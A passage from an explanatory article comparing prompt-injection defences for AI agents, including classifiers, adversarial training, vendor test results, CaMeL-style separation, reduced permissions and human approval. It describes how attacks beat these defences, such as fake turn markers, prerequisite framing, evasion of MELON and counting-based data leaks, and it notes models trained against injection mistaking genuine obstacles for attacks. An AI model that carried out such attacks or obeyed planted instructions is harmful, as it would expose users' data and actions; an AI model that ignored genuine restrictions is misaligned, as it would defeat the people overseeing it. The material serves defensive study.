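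These figures are close to the worst case. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, however much effort that took. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose products rely on similar defences, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate the failures.

### Cleaning and marking the input

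Before building the prompt, a product can remove invisible characters, hidden passages and anything that imitates the prompt's own formatting from the text. This is the earliest point at which it can intervene, and users lose very little because they would not have seen most of the removed text.

Leading teams in Microsoft's contest often inserted the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, so that the email seemed to end and a new request to begin. The organisers removed such markers in the second phase, but they strengthened several other defences at the same time, so the results don't show how much removing the markers helped.

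Cleaning the input would not have stopped one successful entry, a chatty plain-text note written as if from a colleague in trouble with the boss. It asked the reader to send an overdue confirmation and offered pizza and beer as thanks.

Spotlighting marks text as outside material, for example by replacing every space in it with a random string. Nasr and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents with tools. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. A related defence repeats the user's request after the outside text. One adapted attack got past it by presenting the malicious steps as a prerequisite for the user's task.

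Marking text can also make it harder for the model to use. Spotlighting stopped almost every attack when the contest's assistant ran on Microsoft's small Phi-3 model with a long prompt. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could not process the complicated formatting properly, in which case it would also have handled genuine emails badly.

### Injection classifiers

After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on all the main-phase emails that had made the assistant call its email tool. The original text classifier caught 60% of them, an updated version caught 68%, and the LLM judge caught 99.4%. On the harder emails from the second phase, the updated classifier caught 49% and the judge caught 96.5%.

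Teams that eventually beat the judge failed an average of 506 times first, compared with 89 times for the text classifier. The number of failures varied greatly between teams, but a real attacker who sends hundreds of emails to one company risks discovery.

Classifiers also help by forcing attackers to weaken their wording, because explicit commands are more likely to work but easier to detect. In the main phase, about 19% of the emails that the detectors flagged made the assistant call the tool, compared with 4% of those they missed.

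Classifiers are still unreliable against a determined attacker. In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 tests, adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three classifiers, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Those attackers could see each classifier's confidence score, however, which a stranger sending email normally can't. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark with both fixed and adapted attacks, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on every model tested. A buyer who saw only that result would greatly overestimate PIGuard.

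MELON detects prompt injection by running the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the same material. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the material probably caused them. Adapted attacks beat MELON 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked and could tell the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only summarising.

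Combining detectors helped in the contest, where nobody beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini in the second phase. But that phase lasted only five weeks and had fewer participants, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors in their own tests. Combining detectors therefore makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee that they fail.

The main drawback for users is that the defences can withhold harmless emails from the assistant. The contest's organisers set their classifiers to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test emails. At that limit, someone who receives 100 harmless emails a day could have as many as five withheld. An LLM judge also adds a model call for every email it checks.

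### Training models to resist

Developers also train the model to ignore instructions in outside text. This leaves the product's functions intact, and it is the only defence here that acts directly on the step where the model treats outside text as an instruction.

Training on a fixed set of attacks has worked poorly. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, followed 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of Nasr and colleagues' adapted attacks. It also followed 32% of the contest emails that Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed to it, even though nobody had written those emails to target SecAlign. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed about 23% of the same emails, although attacks in the standard agent benchmarks had succeeded against it at most 0.2% of the time.

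Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI now does something similar. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learns through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses that model's attacks to make other models more resistant.

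The newest models resist prompt injection much better than those of 2025. AI companies publish their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August 2026 results for GPT-5.6, with the caveat that they don't measure the probability of a breach in a real product. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* summarises the figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026). VentureBeat covers Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) covers the company's June card for Claude Fable 5.

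| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adapted attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adapted attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 3.77% |
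| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect injection | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Indirect injection | 4.20% |

The GPT-6 figures are 100% minus the robustness scores that 鲍 reports, which are 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. Direct injection by the user now succeeds much less often in these tests, with GPT-6 Sol resisting 99.99% of such attempts. OpenAI's models are therefore still more vulnerable to the kind of attack that email assistants and code-review agents face.

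These numbers can't be used to rank the companies, because each designs its own tests. Comparing versions from the same company is also uncertain. GPT-6 Luna appears less resistant to attacks than GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI may have tested it with stronger attacks. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red for both training and testing, so a model may score well partly because it was trained against the same style of attack.

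An outside test avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the table covers recent models but not the latest ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17. Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a section on prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that card.

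Google's models have improved too. According to SecurityWeek, an automated attack that keeps revising its payloads succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario, and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) presented Gemini 2.5 as the company's most secure model family to date, even though the attack still worked more than half the time. For the current generation, PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark on which any attack has worked against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security monitoring, so it has an interest in finding attacks that others miss, but its claim also implies that Gemini 4 Carbon resisted the attacks in every other known benchmark.

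Google combines a model hardened through training with injection classifiers and safeguards in the surrounding system, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google writes that indirect injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

Training models to resist injection could lead them to mistake genuine restrictions for attacks and ignore them, and this risk could grow as models become more suspicious. In OpenAI's tests of whether models obey system warnings, the models reportedly sometimes mistook the test's obstacles for injection attacks.

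### What a low success rate means over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who can open issues on a public project all day would therefore probably succeed.

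Real attempts are rarely independent, and the true figure can be lower or higher. It is lower when attempts tend to fail together. Suppose one product configuration in 100 always follows a certain payload and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who sends that payload 100 times to one randomly chosen configuration still has only a 1% chance of success. Claude Opus 4.6 showed some of this effect when operating a computer. Each attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so 200 independent attempts would almost always include a breach, but Anthropic measured a breach rate of 78.6%. Some of the test situations were evidently much harder to attack than others. The figure is also lower when a defender notices the first attempts and blocks the sender.

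The true attack success rate is higher when the attacker learns from failures, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did by revising their pull request descriptions after each rejection. Microsoft's contest shows the effect of persistence on a larger scale. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, but well over half the teams beat the text classifier at the hardest level.

A criminal who is willing to take an invoice payment from any company can send one email to each of 10,000 companies, so no single company will see a suspicious number of attempts.

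### Separating the plan from the outsider's text

Other defences are based on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions, so the product is designed to limit the harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

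In the plan-then-execute design, the model writes a fixed plan before it reads any outside text. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the plan is to read today's calendar and then email the result to John. An injected instruction in a calendar invitation can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email contains.

Willison proposed a stricter design that uses two models. Only a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text, while a privileged model handles the tool calls. When the quarantined model extracts something, such as an address, ordinary software stores it under a label and gives the privileged model only the label. The privileged model can then order a message to "address 1" without seeing the stored text, which might contain an instruction.

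CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea further. As Tallam and Miller (2025) explain in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program. As the program runs, CaMeL's software records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Before every tool call, the software checks these records against a written policy. The policy can block an email, for example, if text from a stranger's invitation has influenced the recipient's address. This resembles Hardy's capabilities, because the authority to act depends on records outside the model's control.

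CaMeL depends on its policy check. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with the check turned off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the check on, CaMeL blocked every attack. *AutoDojo* found CaMeL the most effective defence overall. Rewording a payload doesn't help the attacker, because CaMeL checks where the data came from, not how persuasive it is. This protection holds only if the policy is correct, and a large company may need policies for hundreds of tools.

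CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks with it. In *AgentSys*'s (2026) tests without attacks, an agent on GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5% of AgentDojo's tasks with no defence and 30.0% with CaMeL. CaMeL also cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to zero. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% from CaMeL's original evaluation. The choice of model probably explains part of the gap, since writing a whole program in advance is hard for a small model. But *AutoDojo* tested five models, and on four of them CaMeL reduced ordinary usefulness more than any other defence.

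One reason is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing any results. A normal agent can open a file, look at its format and decide what to do next. CaMeL's privileged model has to write a program that handles the format correctly before anything has opened the file. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needed a full description of each tool's output to do reasonably well, and describes adding these as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. Tallam and Miller say that using two models also roughly doubles the number of model calls, so a task that involves reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds.

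Newer systems may reduce the loss. *AgentSys* and *The LLMbda Calculus* describe designs that blocked nearly all attacks while completing about as many tasks as an undefended agent. These results come from the systems' own designers, who have an interest in a favourable comparison with CaMeL.

Separation also doesn't prevent false summaries. CaMeL controls what the agent does but doesn't inspect the answer it gives the user, so a planted security alert could still appear there. Tallam and Miller suggest checking answers for suspicious links and instructions, which would again require a classifier, with the usual weaknesses.

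### Fewer permissions and fewer ways out

A simpler way to limit harm is to give the agent less access, a defence that doesn't depend on how a payload is worded. The live attacks of February 2026 provide good evidence for this. Datadog's rules limited the harm from an attack that had already run a command, and ambient-code's reviewer had no tool for making the change the attacker wanted.

An agent limited to a few tools can still do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is only allowed to search for files and move them. A payload could make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. In Aikido's test, Google's issue-sorting agent had only four commands, and one of them was enough to publish its key. Developers therefore have to restrict the data an agent can access as well as its commands.

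The strictest version lets the model choose only from a list of prepared actions and never shows it their results. A customer-service agent could send someone a link to their last order this way, and planted text in the order could not influence the agent. But such an agent can't summarise an email or review code, because both tasks require reading the outsider's text.

Vendors usually respond by closing exfiltration routes, which takes away users' pictures and working links but doesn't require redesigning the product. Individual blocks worked, but researchers kept finding routes around them.

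Even CaMeL can leak data indirectly. Tallam and Miller describe a program that requests a harmless web page once for each unit of a secret number. The requests contain no private data, but anyone who counts them learns the number. CamoLeak and ZombieAgent relied on a similar principle. Developers can limit such loops or combine the requests into one, but only if they anticipate the problem.

### Human approval

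The last defence against an attack is to require a person's approval before the agent acts. Meta's Rule of Two relies on this when an agent has all three risky properties. Requiring approval preserves every function in principle, but takes up the user's time and attention.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it acceptable for an email assistant to require approval before sending a message on a desktop computer, where the user who requested it can read it first. Checking a message by voice on a smartwatch would be much harder. They also warn against skipping approval for mail inside the company. An internal message can't leak data directly, but an attacker could use one to ask a colleague to approve a dangerous action or ignore a security alert.

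User approval works only if the person can see what is wrong. A hijacked assistant could hide confidential data in a reply using characters that don't appear on screen, and even a careful user would approve it. Instead of asking to install a malicious package, a coding agent could add a line of code that requires it, and the developer might then install the package to make the program work.

To keep people from approving requests without reading them, Tallam and Miller propose three levels of checks. The agent could read calendar entries after a basic automatic check, would need a quick confirmation to move a file if outside text had influenced the action, and would need stronger approval to send email or money. The proposal is sensible, but they did not test it on users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also did not measure how often people approve harmful requests. Human approval therefore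 has weaker experimental support than the automated defences, even though many developers treat it as the final safeguard.

### An email assistant and a review workflow, rebuilt

Suppose a company rebuilds its email assistant on these principles. One model receives only the employee's request and writes the plan, while another reads the mail and has no tools. Ordinary software controls who may receive messages, removes invisible characters from outgoing mail, and shows answers as plain text without images or links. The first three requests below are adapted from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

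| Request | Does it still work? | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the status of a project | Yes, without images or links | An outsider's email makes the summary false |
| Tell my regular collaborators that I'm on holiday | Yes, because software can count past meetings to find the recipients | An outsider who sends enough invitations gets onto the list |
| Reply to this email with the information the sender wants | Only as a draft for the employee to check | The employee overlooks confidential material |
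| Do whatever this email asks | No | None from this function |

EchoLeak would fail against an assistant whose answers cannot load images. The false Gmail alert might still work, because it requires only a summary and a phone number.

A review workflow is harder to rebuild in one respect, because the reviewer has to read the code. That rules out the safest coding agent that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, which never reads outside code and receives only a strictly formatted description of the code's functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. The project can instead limit what happens after the model reads the code. In the version below, the reviewing model sees the pull request and the public repository but has no tools. Separate software holds the API key and the GitHub token, checks the model's output and posts it.

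| Function | Does it still work? | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Label a stranger's pull request | Yes, from a fixed list of labels | Wrong label |
| Comment on the code | Yes | The comment calls a malicious change safe |
| Run the tests | Yes, on a separate runner without secrets | Malicious code runs but finds no keys |
| Compare the change with private issues | No | None from this function |
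| Fix a problem | Only as a suggestion for a maintainer to apply | The maintainer misses a flaw in the suggestion |
| Approve and merge | No, a maintainer decides | The maintainer trusts a false review |

This workflow would have stopped the key thefts in Comment and Control and the package installation at Cline, but a persuasive description could still mislead the reviewer.

A product manager could object that these designs remove what people want from an agent. Users can already search their mail and write replies themselves. They want an assistant that can read a customer's email, work out what the customer needs and deal with it, which means letting the customer's text determine what happens next. CaMeL's completion rates suggest that the lost functionality goes beyond a few unusual requests.

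Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that nobody can currently secure a general-purpose agent, but that developers can secure agents built for particular jobs. They argue that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted text, so a secured assistant could still handle most requests. The first table supports this for summaries and announcements. The argument is weaker for replies, because the sender's question determines what the assistant has to look up, and many people would want an assistant mainly for replies.

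Better engineering alone can't make some requests safe. CaMeL and three other systems all had trouble with cases in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, such as by making a payment it specifies. If an attacker controls the document, the agent follows the user's instructions by paying the attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats this as a limit of tracking where data comes from, since the software can establish that the payment details came from an outsider but not whether the user meant to trust that outsider. The assistant can refuse such requests or show the user the payee and amount before paying.
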